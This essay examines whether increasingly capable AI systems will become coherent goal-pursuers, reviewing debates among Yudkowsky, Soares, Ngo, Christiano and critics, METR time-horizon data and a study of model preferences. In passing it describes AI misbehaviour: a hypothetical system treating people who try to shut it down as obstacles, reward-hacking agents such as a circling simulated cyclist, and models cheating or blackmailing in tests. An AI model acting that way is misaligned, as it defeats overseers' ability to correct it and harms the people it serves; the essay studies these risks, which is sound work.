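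Later in the conversation he described a much higher bar. He doubted that anyone could get an AI to design microscopic machinery or organisms that build two strawberries identical down to their cells without the world ending. He expected the first system able to do this to be "laserlike", meaning that it focuses everything it does on an outcome. More generally, he put the bar at about the ability to invent a whole engineering discipline in a field that can't be simulated in full detail with modest computing power. People would recognize an AI that had done this, and if it then showed no sign of focusing on any outcome, it would be a clear counterexample.

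Below that bar, Yudkowsky committed himself to much less. Soares, who was moderating, suggested that Yudkowsky's view ruled out a long period in which AI systems were somewhere between shallow memorizers of patterns and laserlike pursuers of goals. Yudkowsky disagreed and said such a period was "allowed". Someone who thinks today's models are in that middle range can't use them to refute his claim about the strawberries, but can still use them to test his claim about novel problems.

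### Soares's long projects

Two years later, Soares's condition was success at long projects, such as large and novel pieces of engineering or a series of books with plenty of foreshadowing. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, he wrote that it would be "a contradiction" or at least "an extreme surprise" if an AI started to succeed at these without also wanting more things. He used "wanting" in the behaviorist sense of bringing about the same outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles.

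Long real-world projects run into unforeseen problems. A system that took up a new aim each time would rarely finish anything, so one that does finish must keep returning to its original target. Soares illustrated the difference with a blender. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to describe it as having a goal, whatever was going on inside it.

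Whether the claim can be tested depends on whether Soares means that success without wanting is a contradiction or only an extreme surprise. If it is a contradiction, then finishing a long, obstacle-filled project is wanting by definition, and no experiment could separate the two. Soares himself called the point almost tautological. If it would only be an extreme surprise, the claim can be tested. For example, a model that overcomes every obstacle in its assigned work might or might not show the same persistence elsewhere. A later reviewer complained that the post left unclear what Soares was arguing for or against.

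The same reviewer nevertheless liked the idea that models' lack of wants and their failure at long projects are the same shortcoming. On this view, if engineers get models to found and run companies, as investors hope, the models will also have wants, and people who feel safe because models lack them will lose that reason.

Soares did not say how long a project an AI must be able to handle before it starts to want things. He treated wanting as a matter of degree, and granted that even a chess program shows a little of it, since it steers the board toward checkmate however you move. His claim doesn't really need a threshold, because it is about a correlation between wanting and the ability to handle longer projects. If models that can handle longer projects are no more persistent than others in pursuing their targets, the claim fails at any level of capability. Testers would have to measure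 persistence separately from success on the projects.

Wanting is also narrower than coherence, since a system could persist with every project until it was finished and still pay for taxi rides that take it back to where it started. One defender of the case for AI risk has argued that coherence may come much later than the danger does. On that view, developers who keep pushing an AI to solve harder problems will first make it relentless, which begins to set it against people, and its conflicting goals get resolved later. If so, someone who tests models for coherence may be looking for a stage that models don't have to reach for the argument for danger to hold.

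### Why there is no date

The main warning of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares, is that everyone will die if anyone uses anything like present methods to build superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task. The warning gives no date. Superintelligence isn't a useful threshold for coherence either, because a model could fall far short of it and still be far more capable than anything that existed when the early texts appeared. *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the danger, which was written independently of the book, says that AI able to do anything a human can now seems within reach because of recent progress. That is a claim about when the capability might arrive, and it sets no deadline for coherence.

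In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky made a checkable statement about timing when he said he expected AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars reached the market. Two months later he called this incautious and replaced "expect" with wording closer to a tentative guess. The statement also didn't give a date for coherence, since an AI could cause a catastrophe without being coherent.

Other writers on AI risk have chosen dates. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith assessed the danger up to 2070. Carlsmith chose that date partly so that many readers, or their children, could expect to live to see the claims "falsified or confirmed", but added that the main arguments don't depend on when AI arrives.

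"AI will be coherent by 2026" combines a prediction about how fast capability will grow with a prediction about what capability will bring. If research had stalled in 2022, the combined prediction would have failed even though nobody had built the systems it was about. That is a good reason to leave out the date, but the claim could still have specified a capability level.

### Where models stood in late 2026

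The usual measure of how long a project a model can handle is its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) found that models' abilities were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that, on METR's original chart, the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months, an eightfold increase in a year. These researchers' November update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. But a large engineering project takes a team months or years.

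The exact horizons are uncertain. METR estimates a task's length from how long it took the people who completed it, and people differ a lot in speed. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that if METR's human times were all wrong by about as much as individuals differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 10 hours, for example, could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. Counting the people who tried and failed would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate of growth is much more certain, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation.

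A bigger difficulty is that METR measures time, whereas Soares's argument is about surprises. A task can take an expert several days because it requires a lot of careful work, even if nothing unexpected goes wrong. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests favor neat tasks because machines must be able to grade them. Naam cites internal data from OpenAI and Google that show much shorter horizons on real work, which is messier. Between June and October, the length of real task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time also grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Messy work is the better test of Soares's claim. Models have clearly moved toward the kind of project he described, but they are further from it than METR's chart suggests.

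The evidence is much clearer on novel problems. AI systems proved a series of open results in mathematics and computer science during 2026. One of them concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The method taught in algorithms classes takes about n² steps for n numbers, and decades of work had improved on it only slightly. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps.

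For a billion numbers, this saves less than 2% of the steps if we ignore constant factors, so its importance is theoretical. Many researchers had assumed that no saving of this kind was possible and had based a theory of which problems are hard on that assumption. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, which the two researchers then simplified and extended. They had tried similar approaches using other algebraic identities and failed. Because earlier work had linked 3SUM to many other problems, the same idea gives faster methods for finding the shortest routes between all points in a network and for comparing RNA structures.

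It is hard to deny that systems like this solve novel problems, and with a series of such results in one year, "lots" seems fair too. But the results don't clearly fit the strawberry example. A computer can check a proof line by line with little computation, so mathematics is nearly the opposite of a field that can't be simulated in detail without a lot of computation.

| Condition for coherence or wanting | Source | Had AI met it by late 2026? |
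|---|---|---|
| Strong, general optimization | Arbital | Too vague to judge, unless someone measures the pressure separately from its effects |
| Enough power to affect whether humanity survives | Arbital | Too vague to judge. The entry gives no test |
| Solving lots of novel problems | Yudkowsky, 2021 | Yes, in mathematics and computer science |
| Inventing an engineering discipline without cheap, detailed simulations | Yudkowsky, 2021 | No |
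| Success at long projects | Soares, 2023 | Partly. Models complete longer and longer checkable tasks, but do worse on messy work |

The condition about novel problems has the most immediate consequences, because anyone who relies on Yudkowsky's 2021 prediction can no longer dismiss an incoherent frontier model as too weak to count. They can still say that the model is an exception or that its choices are roughly coherent, but those replies get weaker as more models fail and as the failures get larger. The "too weak" reply could have been used indefinitely.

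### Wanting only what the prompt asks for

If models can now finish some long tasks, we might expect to see the wanting that Soares predicted. Whether we do depends on what "want" means, which Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, disputed in the comments on Soares's post. He objected that a system can be good at finding ways to achieve X, and at adapting them to obstacles, only because someone asked it for X. If asked for Y instead, it would work just as hard on Y. People can then control what it wants by changing the prompt, but the arguments for AI risk depend on wants that people can't control or test for. Christiano thought the post was persuasive mostly because it switched between these two meanings.

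Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that a system that wanted whatever its prompt specified would be very safe but would still want things. Soares claimed in the post's title that long-horizon ability correlates with wanting, not that the wanting is hidden or uncontrollable. Kokotajlo preferred to establish that capable systems want things before arguing about whether people will be able to see and control what they want. He doubted that people would be able to if developers kept using large amounts of reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results.

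Kokotajlo is right about what the title says, but on his reading the prediction is so easy to satisfy that it tells us little. Any model that works around a few bugs to finish a program counts as wanting something, even if only for a few hours and because a user asked. Soares's post ends with a system that treats the people trying to shut it down as one more obstacle, and finishing a program doesn't imply that a model would do the same.

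Other commenters showed that whether an AI seems to want things depends on what the observer examines. A chess program plans many moves ahead and adapts to its opponent, but it does nothing to stop someone from tipping over the board. Another commenter imagined a language model with no aims of its own inside a program that keeps asking it for the next step toward some goal. An observer who studied only the model would find no wanting, but one who studied the model and program together might find a great deal. Developers generally use models for long tasks inside programs like this, so a test of Soares's claim should probably cover the whole system and include obstacles from outside the assigned task.

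Wanting in Christiano's sense would show up as an aim that stays the same when the prompt changes. Soares expected capable systems to end up with aims different from those their developers had trained or asked for, much as humans invented birth control even though evolution had shaped them to have descendants. But he does not say in his post how long a project a system would have to complete before we should expect it to have such an aim.

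## The charge that the goalposts have moved, and the replies

Critics consider Soares's failure to name a project length typical of how people defend the older writing. When they complain about moving goalposts, they may mean that the theory has never predicted anything successfully, that its defenders changed it after language models appeared, or that we should prefer a theory that predicts today's AI to one that implies so little about it. These complaints need different evidence. A theory can have no successes even if nobody has altered it, and people sometimes improve a theory by altering it.

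### Ngo asks for a successful prediction

In a written conversation with Yudkowsky in September 2021, Ngo granted that expected utility might be a deep idea about intelligence. But deep ideas usually turn out to explain things they weren't devised to explain, so Ngo asked what this one had successfully predicted.

Yudkowsky answered that the predictions of a deep theory rarely look new, because people have usually noticed the same facts already. His example was evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. Everybody knew that already, but no other theory of the mind specifically implies it, and without evolution there might just as well be creatures that love rolling down hills. He said expected utility similarly predicts that people want some things more than others, and that someone who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that stops them making it.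 He thought the Apollo program was especially good evidence, because humans went to the Moon even though natural selection had shaped them to get by on the savanna.

The Moon landings show that a general ability to plan can work far outside the conditions that produced it. They are weaker evidence about coherence, since the engineers who worked on Apollo would probably have chosen inconsistently in the Allais gambles, as many people do.

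Ngo objected that it's easy to fit a theory to facts you already know. He said clever people have often overestimated how well a beautiful theory matched old data, and that advance prediction is nearly the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky replied that theories differ in how well they explain the past, as long as people derive the explanations validly. He added that we have only two major examples of general optimization, natural selection and humans, so anyone who forecasts AI is relying on some theory about those two, even if they claim to be too modest to have one. Ngo thought having so few examples made it worse that nobody had used the theory to discover anything new about them.

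They then argued about what kind of thing expected utility is. Yudkowsky asked what the notion of probability had ever predicted. Ngo suggested most applications of the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many independent measurements tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that in that case he should get credit for every algorithm that uses expected utility, such as the rules for when to stop searching and accept an offer. He considered this an easy kind of success, and Ngo thought it only a little better than nothing.

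A reader later proposed a more impressive example from reinforcement learning. Many of its algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which requires the value of a situation to equal its immediate reward plus the best expected value among the situations that could come next. A program can start with random values, adjust them until they are consistent with one another, and learn to play Atari games well. The example shows that engineers can make capable systems by building in expected utility. The disputed claim is that systems will come to resemble expected-utility maximizers even if nobody designs them that way.

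In the comments, Yudkowsky compared expected utility to calculus. He argued that the sensible question for Newton was how anyone knew that the planets moved as his equations described, and that it would have been silly to ask for a valuable object that calculus had produced. Ngo answered that everyone could see how to apply calculus to planets, but that applying expected utility to a large neural network depended on Yudkowsky's intuitions. He compared this to the position of an outsider when the investor George Soros says that some event confirms his theory of "reflexivity". Ngo wanted advance predictions for the same reason that people ask each other to bet, to find out whether an idea is definite enough to be wrong.

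Ngo seems to me to have the stronger argument, because the claim that capable AI will be coherent is about machines and no theorem can settle it. But Yudkowsky did offer a prediction in that conversation, about networks that solve many novel problems, though nobody could test it properly in 2021. He was also less certain than his critics sometimes suggest. He said that if the subject were thermodynamics, he would simply tell people their perpetual motion machine wouldn't work, but about AI he preferred to say how things looked and watch for surprises.

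### What to do when a prediction fails

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, answered Ngo's request with a prediction about bacteria. A bacterium can often turn substance A into substance B and B back into A, which is useful because its surroundings may contain plenty of one and little of the other. Running both reactions at once would usually waste energy, like the taxi rides that end where they began. Wentworth therefore predicted that the cell would suppress one of them.

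More generally, an observer should be able to assign a value to every substance in the cell so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. The value of a store such as fat should be a weighted sum of its values in the different environments the organism might soon face, with consistent weights, which would make it an expected utility.

Wentworth had seen no data on whether any of this was true. He expected some exceptions, because cells sometimes burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to respond quickly, so a cycle that looks wasteful may let the cell respond faster. If biologists found a cycle that broke the rule, he expected it to do something useful. If they looked carefully and found no use for it, he would count that heavily against expected utility theory.

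One reader objected that this sounded like a theory its defenders would keep even if its predictions failed. Another defended Wentworth with a comparison to thermodynamics, which limits how efficiently an engine can turn heat into work (the Carnot limit). If an engine seemed to beat this limit, a sensible person would look for a hidden source of energy before giving up thermodynamics, although enough such engines would eventually change their mind. A third added that thermodynamics follows from more basic facts about physics, so a critic has to find the faulty step in the argument rather than just ask for more predictions.

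Ngo replied that this put the burden of proof in the wrong place. People also claim to have deep theories that connect AI with capitalism, or intelligence with ethics, and an outsider who accepts one of these theories without evidence has no good reason to reject the others. I would add that physicists are patient with thermodynamics because it has passed many tests. Expected utility deserves less patience because it has passed very few as a theory of what training does to neural networks.

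Still, Wentworth was right that one failed prediction rarely refutes a theory. Deriving a prediction from a theory requires auxiliary assumptions, which can also be false. Someone who predicts that a language model will refuse to pay for taxi rides that bring it back to where it started is assuming that the model is capable enough, that its training discouraged waste, and that it values the money. If the model takes the rides, the theory or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but the result doesn't show which.

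Yudkowsky had already run into this problem with his arguments about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself better at improving itself. He had not foreseen how far developers would get just by adding computing power. He told Ngo that his arguments were sound but about the wrong subject. Ngo answered that they rested on an unstated assumption that nothing else would make them irrelevant, and that they were incorrect once this assumption was included. Yudkowsky agreed and said that people should learn to state such assumptions.

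The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to distinguish a reasonable repair from an excuse. If people change an auxiliary assumption to save a theory, the change should yield new predictions, and at least some of them should come true. By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory implied. They supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet must be, and in 1846 found Neptune close to that position. When Mercury strayed too, some astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit. Vulcan was a respectable idea because astronomers could work out where to look for it, but the failure to find it counted against Newton's theory.

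By this standard, Wentworth's reply is a good one, because it gives biologists a particular kind of thing to look for. "The model isn't capable enough yet" is a poor reply unless the speaker says how capable it would have to be. If a defender says instead that a model pays for circular rides because its training never penalized waste, developers could penalize waste on other tasks and see whether the model stops paying for the rides. Soares's explanation also meets the standard, because if a lack of wants and a failure at long projects are the same shortcoming, they should disappear together.

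A defender could still legitimately revise the claim again and again, adding a new prediction each time, and have every prediction fail. Lakatos and Wentworth would both count that against the defender.

### Did the claim change after language models appeared?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of always fitting their theory to the evidence afterwards. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, and wrote the essay in response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would get models with today's abilities to behave in a friendly way, yet maintained each time that their views had been compatible with the new evidence all along. According to the essay, either Yudkowsky and Soares are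 reinterpreting their old claims or the claims were always too vague to be wrong, and both are equally bad because either way the theory only explains things after the fact.

The difference matters for the claim about coherence because anyone can check the dates. If people had rewritten the claim, we would expect earlier texts to predict coherence from the start and later ones to predict it only once AI became more capable.

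| Date | Text or event | When AI is supposed to be coherent |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Omohundro's paper and lecture on AI drives | As learning and self-improvement push advanced systems toward the rational economic agent |
| 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | From the start, in an imagined case where a programmer writes the goal in directly |
| 2015 | Last update to Arbital's entry on powerful agents | Once strong, general optimization has shaped the system |
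| 2020 | OpenAI introduces GPT-3, a language model | |
| September 2021 | Yudkowsky's conversation with Ngo | By default, once a network solves many novel problems |
| November 2023 | Soares's post on long projects | Wanting grows along with success at long projects |
| November 2025 | Barnett and colleagues publish their essay | |

The Arbital entry that explains how optimization removes incoherence belongs to the same group as the entry in the table. Yudkowsky wrote most of that group between 2015 and 2017, several years before GPT-3. The endpoint reading is therefore older than the models that people now use it to excuse, so the charge of rewriting fails on this point. The best evidence for the charge is Bostrom's programmer and Omohundro's chess robot, but neither is a forecast that every early AI would be consistent.

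The expected route to coherence did change. Omohundro thought that AI systems would become more rational partly by rewriting themselves. In 2021 Yudkowsky said he had always meant recursive self-improvement as a way for already advanced AI to go much further, not as the way AI would reach human-level generality. Developers have since made AI highly capable mainly by training larger models on more data and tasks. Defenders now have to rely more on the argument that training removes incoherence, which differs from the argument about self-modification but has the same conclusion.

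The essay by Barnett and colleagues is also mostly about a different claim, that AI systems will have alien preferences and kill everyone. Whether a system is friendly or hostile doesn't determine whether it is coherent. Their complaint that nobody predicted such agreeable models may be fair, but it doesn't show that anyone changed the prediction about coherence. Their other explanation, that the old claims were too vague, fits the coherence prediction much better, since the early texts didn't specify a level of capability.

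Christiano's version of the complaint was about the future. In the comments on Soares's 2023 post, he asked Soares what task, for example, AI couldn't do before it started to want things, and at what point he would change his mind. Christiano suspected the answer would be something like going to the Moon, and that Soares would still be writing such posts after AI had made research and development ten times faster. He thought models were doing longer and longer tasks without the kind of wanting that matters for AI risk, so people who had expected that wanting should already have changed their minds somewhat.

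Another commenter answered with a test that Soares had proposed elsewhere. Developers would train a model only on text from before 1990 and ask it what a superintelligent machine should do. Soares did not expect the coming generation of models to think of the indirect answers that researchers later developed, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more. This prediction is definite and testable in principle, but it concerns how deeply a model can think, so a model's success would not show whether it wanted anything.

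Kokotajlo replied more directly that he had never expected language models as such to behave much like agents. He expected more agent-like systems to arrive before any catastrophe, and thought that models with the right prompts and supporting programs were already moving in that direction. This is consistent with the older texts, but it doesn't answer Christiano's question about when to update. A tenfold speedup of research would be a sensible point to agree on, because people could try to measure it and because it would be hard to call AI weak after that. Soares never accepted it as a deadline, so he could keep writing such posts without breaking a promise.

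Successful predictions are disputed too. In the discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter recalled someone giving MIRI or Yudkowsky credit for predicting the ways in which language models misbehave, and argued that the credit belonged to others. Reinforcement learning researchers had seen programs exploit badly chosen rewards long before. In a 1998 paper, a simulated cyclist got a reward for riding toward its goal and no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius. Warning that more powerful systems would do the same may have been wise, but it wasn't a new prediction in Lakatos's sense. The cyclist is also a caution for anyone testing coherence, because its circling could look aimless even though every lap earned it reward.

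### Should a theory lose for saying nothing about the present?

A critic of MIRI argued that people who understand intelligence well enough to be nearly certain of disaster should also be able to make some unusual predictions about AI before the disaster happens. In the critic's comparison, we would expect someone who announced that an asteroid was about to hit the Earth to be able to say where it was in the sky tonight.

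We can sometimes predict where a process will end without knowing much about how it gets there. Anyone can predict that a hot cup of tea will be at room temperature tomorrow without predicting how it swirls as it cools. But they would also predict that the tea will be cooler in ten minutes than it is now. Likewise, if more optimization tends to remove incoherence, we should expect some gain in coherence along the way, unless there is a reason for it all to come at the end.

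In an exchange on LessWrong, one participant said they expected AI to look pretty great until it "explodes". A critic replied that this was a weakness, because a theory that allows almost anything before the explosion spreads its probability over many outcomes. The critic argued that it should therefore lose credibility relative to a theory that puts most of its probability on what actually happens.

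The first participant answered that their short-term predictions were probably the same as the critic's, so short-term results should favor neither view. Evidence that could distinguish the two views would come later, when everyone might be dead. The participant would count it against their view if people were still alive in twenty or thirty years. That is a real commitment, but it concerns survival rather than coherence.

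The critic denied that the predictions were the same and listed several places where they thought the older ideas had done badly. Work on the difficulty of self-reference suggested that AI would struggle to judge its own future behavior, but developers had successfully trained models by having them check their own training examples against written principles. The critic had also told the other participant in person that researchers would be able to steer a model by adding a direction to its internal activity, and the other had expected the opposite. That would be a fair test because both made their predictions beforehand.

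One item on the list concerned a well-known argument about coherence, that the simplest way for a network to do well in training is to learn a single goal and general machinery for achieving it. The critic thought this should also be true of small networks, and mentioned one that had several redundant internal representations of the square it was supposed to reach. This example is suggestive, but the argument's supporters had not themselves predicted that networks so small would have unified goals. They could reasonably reply that a toy network doesn't have enough different tasks to need a general goal.

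Another participant objected to testing the classical worries against present AI at all. If one person has a theory of good moves in Go and another has a theory of chess, the participant argued, a chess game shouldn't lower anyone's opinion of the Go theory. The participant said the classical worries concern what happens after AI reaches general, human-level intelligence, so people should judge them by their arguments. The participant also accepted that successful predictions about present AI would not count in favor of the worries.

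That is at least consistent, but not everyone on that side is. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares call language models a noisy source of evidence when the models are friendly, but cite cheating, blackmail in tests and an antisemitic chatbot as behavior their theory predicts. A partial defense is that developers train models to sound friendly, so friendliness is unsurprising on either view, while bad behavior that survives the training may be more informative. But that depends on how likely each theory made the bad behavior, and Barnett and colleagues point out that humans do all of these things too.

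Limiting a theory to more capable models makes more sense for some behaviors than for others. In a line-by-line reply to the essay, a commenter signing as S.K. argued that we learn little from the absence of AI plots to kill everyone, because no known model could take over or survive without people. A model that wanted to would gain nothing by trying. But even a weak model can gain from coherence. If it values money, it benefits by refusing to pay for three taxi rides that take it back to where it started. A defender of the theory may still say that the model isn't clever enough to notice the circle, but a tester can check that by asking it to explain the rides.

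Someone could also accept everything the critic says about today's models and add that AI above some higher level of capability will be coherent. This combined view predicts the present exactly as well as the critic's, so nothing we observe today can favor one over the other. Today's evidence neither refutes nor supports the added claim, so anyone who makes it needs an independent reason to believe it. For the coherence claim, that reason is the argument that optimization removes waste.

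Yudkowsky accepted that people should get credit for predicting the present. In another of their 2021 sessions, he and Ngo discussed whether GPT-3's abilities were evidence against his views. He said they were some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who had made something like an advance prediction about them. But they didn't persuade Yudkowsky that developers could reach human-equivalent performance just by making the same design enormously larger.

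### Are both sides equally untestable?

MIRI had already shifted from technical alignment research toward policy, communications and governance research when it published a blog post about its communications strategy in May 2024 (MIRI, 2024). In the discussion that followed, Barnett complained that MIRI's researchers rarely made new predictions about what would happen before AI doom. He thought that if they understood the world well enough to be so confident of doom, they should be able to help others check that understanding in advance.

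Kokotajlo answers complaints of this kind by arguing that falsifiability is a relation between two theories, so it makes no sense to call one theory unfalsifiable on its own. If two people expect the same things for the next five years, neither can use those years to refute the other, and it would be arbitrary to call only one of their theories unfalsifiable. People who warned about AI did make different predictions from people who thought that general AI was impossible in our lifetimes or that it would consist of separate tools. Many skeptics have since accepted that powerful AI is on its way, and Kokotajlo found it frustrating that some of them now complain that the remaining disagreement is untestable.

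Martin Randall, another commenter, argued that falsifiability isn't symmetric. He gave the example of one person who believes that Jesus will return some day and another who believes that he never will. A return tomorrow would refute the second belief, but a day without one wouldn't refute either. Kokotajlo replied that the believer should give at least a small probability to a return tomorrow, so each day without one is slight evidence against the belief, and enough such days could refute it. He also noted that hardly any theory is strictly falsifiable, since even respectable theories of the cosmos allow a tiny chance of almost any observation.

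Randall thought people could deal with the cosmic examples by stating their background assumptions. He preferred to call two theories with the same predictions indistinguishable, and to keep "unfalsifiable" for a theory that no observation could contradict. A theory that allows everything its rivals allow and adds nothing new is less likely to be contradicted than they are.

His example was a 2007 MIRI post about the power of intelligence, from which he drew the predictions that an AI can make money, be charismatic or send a ship to Mars. He thought these had aged well, but they were never at risk of being falsified, because a model without charisma would not show that no AI could have any. The claim that AI will be coherent at some level of capability has the same form.

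Whether Kokotajlo or Randall is right about coherence depends on what the rival claims. If the rival claims only that there is no capability level above which all AI systems are coherent, Kokotajlo is right, because no finite set of observations can refute either view. A coherent system doesn't refute the rival, since a more capable one may be incoherent. But if the rival claims that AI will remain visibly incoherent at every level, Randall is right and the rival has taken the greater risk, because a single capable and coherent system would refute the rival, while no single incoherent system would refute the defender.

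Kokotajlo's reply about the believer who waits is more useful than the argument about definitions, because it shows how to make an open-ended claim lose support over time. This works only if the person who holds the claim says how likely the predicted event is on each day.

### What the wait should cost

Another participant in the LessWrong exchange made a related point about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. The participant argued that nearly everyone expected the method to stop working at some level of ability, and that it would be very good news if it kept working up to the level of John von Neumann, or twenty IQ points beyond. So someone who learned nothing from seeing it work at each higher level must either think the breaking point doesn't matter or have known beforehand where it was. Another person rejected both options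 and said that things had gone as expected. That person expected the method to fail on systems that were hard to interpret, pursued goals strongly and understood their own situation well, and didn't think GPT-4 was such a system.

The same reasoning applies to coherence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a defender is 80% confident that AI becomes coherent above some level of capability, and thinks the threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the next ten doublings of capability. For simplicity, assume that people will recognize coherence as soon as it arrives, and that AI will stay incoherent throughout if the claim is false.

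Five doublings without coherence rule out half of the possible thresholds. The claim's share of the original probability falls to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, while the share for its denial stays at 0.2. The defender's confidence should therefore be 0.4 / 0.6, or about 67%. After eight doublings, the claim's share is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and confidence should be 0.16 / 0.36, or about 44%. The last column of the table shows the results if the defender instead puts a 50% chance on the threshold lying beyond the tenth doubling and spreads the other 50% evenly over the first ten.

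| Doublings without coherence | Confidence if the threshold must fall within ten doublings | Confidence if half the probability lies beyond ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 76% | 78% |
| 5 | 67% | 75% |
| 8 | 44% | 71% |
| 10 | 0% | 67% |

Someone with the first set of expectations should give early failures little weight and later ones much more. They could reasonably remain fairly confident after five doublings, though a critic might see this as stubbornness. If capability means METR's time horizon and it doubles every four months, five doublings would take only 20 months. Ten would take 40 months and would lengthen a 10-hour horizon to about 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work.

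The second defender loses much less confidence because they put so much of the probability beyond the tenth doubling. That isn't dishonest if they say so at the start and don't raise the threshold after each failure. But if a defender never says how likely the threshold is to fall in any range, nobody can work out how much, if at all, an incoherent model should lower their confidence.

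## Whether larger models have more consistent preferences

Defenders could get some idea of when to expect coherence by checking whether models are already becoming more coherent. If optimization removes waste gradually, stronger models should choose more consistently than weaker ones, even if none is fully coherent yet. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reported this trend, which is the closest the endpoint reading has to a confirmed prediction. More demanding tests in 2026 gave less clear results.

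### Kayaks and asteroids

The team, based mainly at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wrote 500 short descriptions of things that might happen. In some, "you" receive a kayak or become a fry cook at McDonald's, while in others an asteroid devastates the Earth or global poverty falls by 10%. They showed a model two descriptions, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each description.

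There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about only 9,000 or so, mostly those where the choice was hard to predict. From the answers they estimated two numbers for each outcome: an average utility μ, and a variance σ² for how much that utility seems to fluctuate between answers. If the fluctuations are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance of choosing x over y is

Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

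where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 1, an online storage account has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the kayak about 84% of the time. A computer adjusts all 1,000 numbers until the predictions match the answers as closely as possible.

Shah's objection that any behavior maximizes some utility function doesn't apply here, because Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome the same two numbers in every comparison and tested those numbers on pairs they had left out of the fitting. In the version of the paper they presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they also fitted utilities to randomly generated answers. Those utilities predicted 50.3% of the held-out choices, about chance, while the utilities fitted to GPT-4o's answers predicted 92.0%. Some of the other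 8% may be near-ties, where even a perfectly consistent chooser's answers would be hard to predict.

### Consistency rose with exam scores

The team tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, ranging from a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to GPT-4o. They measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects.

| Measure | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|
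| How often fitted utilities predict held-out choices | 0.76 |
| How one-sided the model's choices are, on average | 0.87 |
| Rate of circular preferences among three outcomes (logarithm) | −0.79 |
| Gap between a gamble's utility and its expected utility, odds stated | −0.87 |
| The same gap, odds left for the model to work out | −0.68 |
| How often free-form answers name the option with the highest utility | 0.87 |

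These are strong correlations. MMLU scores account for about 57% of the variation between models in the first measure (0.76 squared) and about 76% in the second. Circular preferences, the taxi rider's mistake, became much rarer. The paper reports a rate below 1% for the largest models, although its figure for GPT-4o works out at about 2.5%.

The gambles test expected utility most directly. The researchers used the model's choices to estimate the utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared it with the average utility of the two prizes. If $100 has a utility of 0.8 and nothing has −0.4, the gamble's utility should be 0.2. Another version didn't state the odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be close to the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. In both versions, the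 gap between the gamble's utility and the average was smaller for stronger models.

This is much like Yudkowsky's 2021 prediction that networks which solve many novel problems would by default roughly multiply the value of outcomes by their likelihood. It also fits Omohundro's view that AI systems converge on acting like rational economic agents, and no developer had written a utility function into these models. But Yudkowsky had not proposed this measurement, and the models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, before AI systems were solving many novel problems. They are therefore better evidence that models are becoming more coherent than that they are already coherent.

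One result in the paper suggests the opposite. The researchers offered models $1,000 now or another sum in up to five years, and the stronger models' answers came closer to a hyperbolic curve, on which the value of money falls quickly over the first months of delay and slowly after that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that money n months away is worth 1/(1 + 0.1n) of its face value. Then $1,000 now is better than $1,080 in a month, which is worth $982. But $1,080 in 13 months, worth $470, is better than $1,000 in 12 months, worth $455. Someone who chooses the $1,080 today will therefore want to switch to the $1,000 when it comes due a year from now, and may pay to do so.

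Mazeika and colleagues interpreted the curve as a sign that models care considerably about the distant future. They only asked models to choose between money now and money later, so they did not observe any model switch preferences. Still, on this measure, the stronger models look more like people and less like ideal agents.

### Copying consistent people

People also tend to discount the future hyperbolically, which suggests another explanation for the whole trend, that models are getting better at imitating people. Most people would rather receive a kayak than see an asteroid devastate the Earth, and what they write reflects that. A model that imitates human text better should therefore give more consistent answers about kayaks and asteroids, even if no pressure against waste has shaped its preferences.

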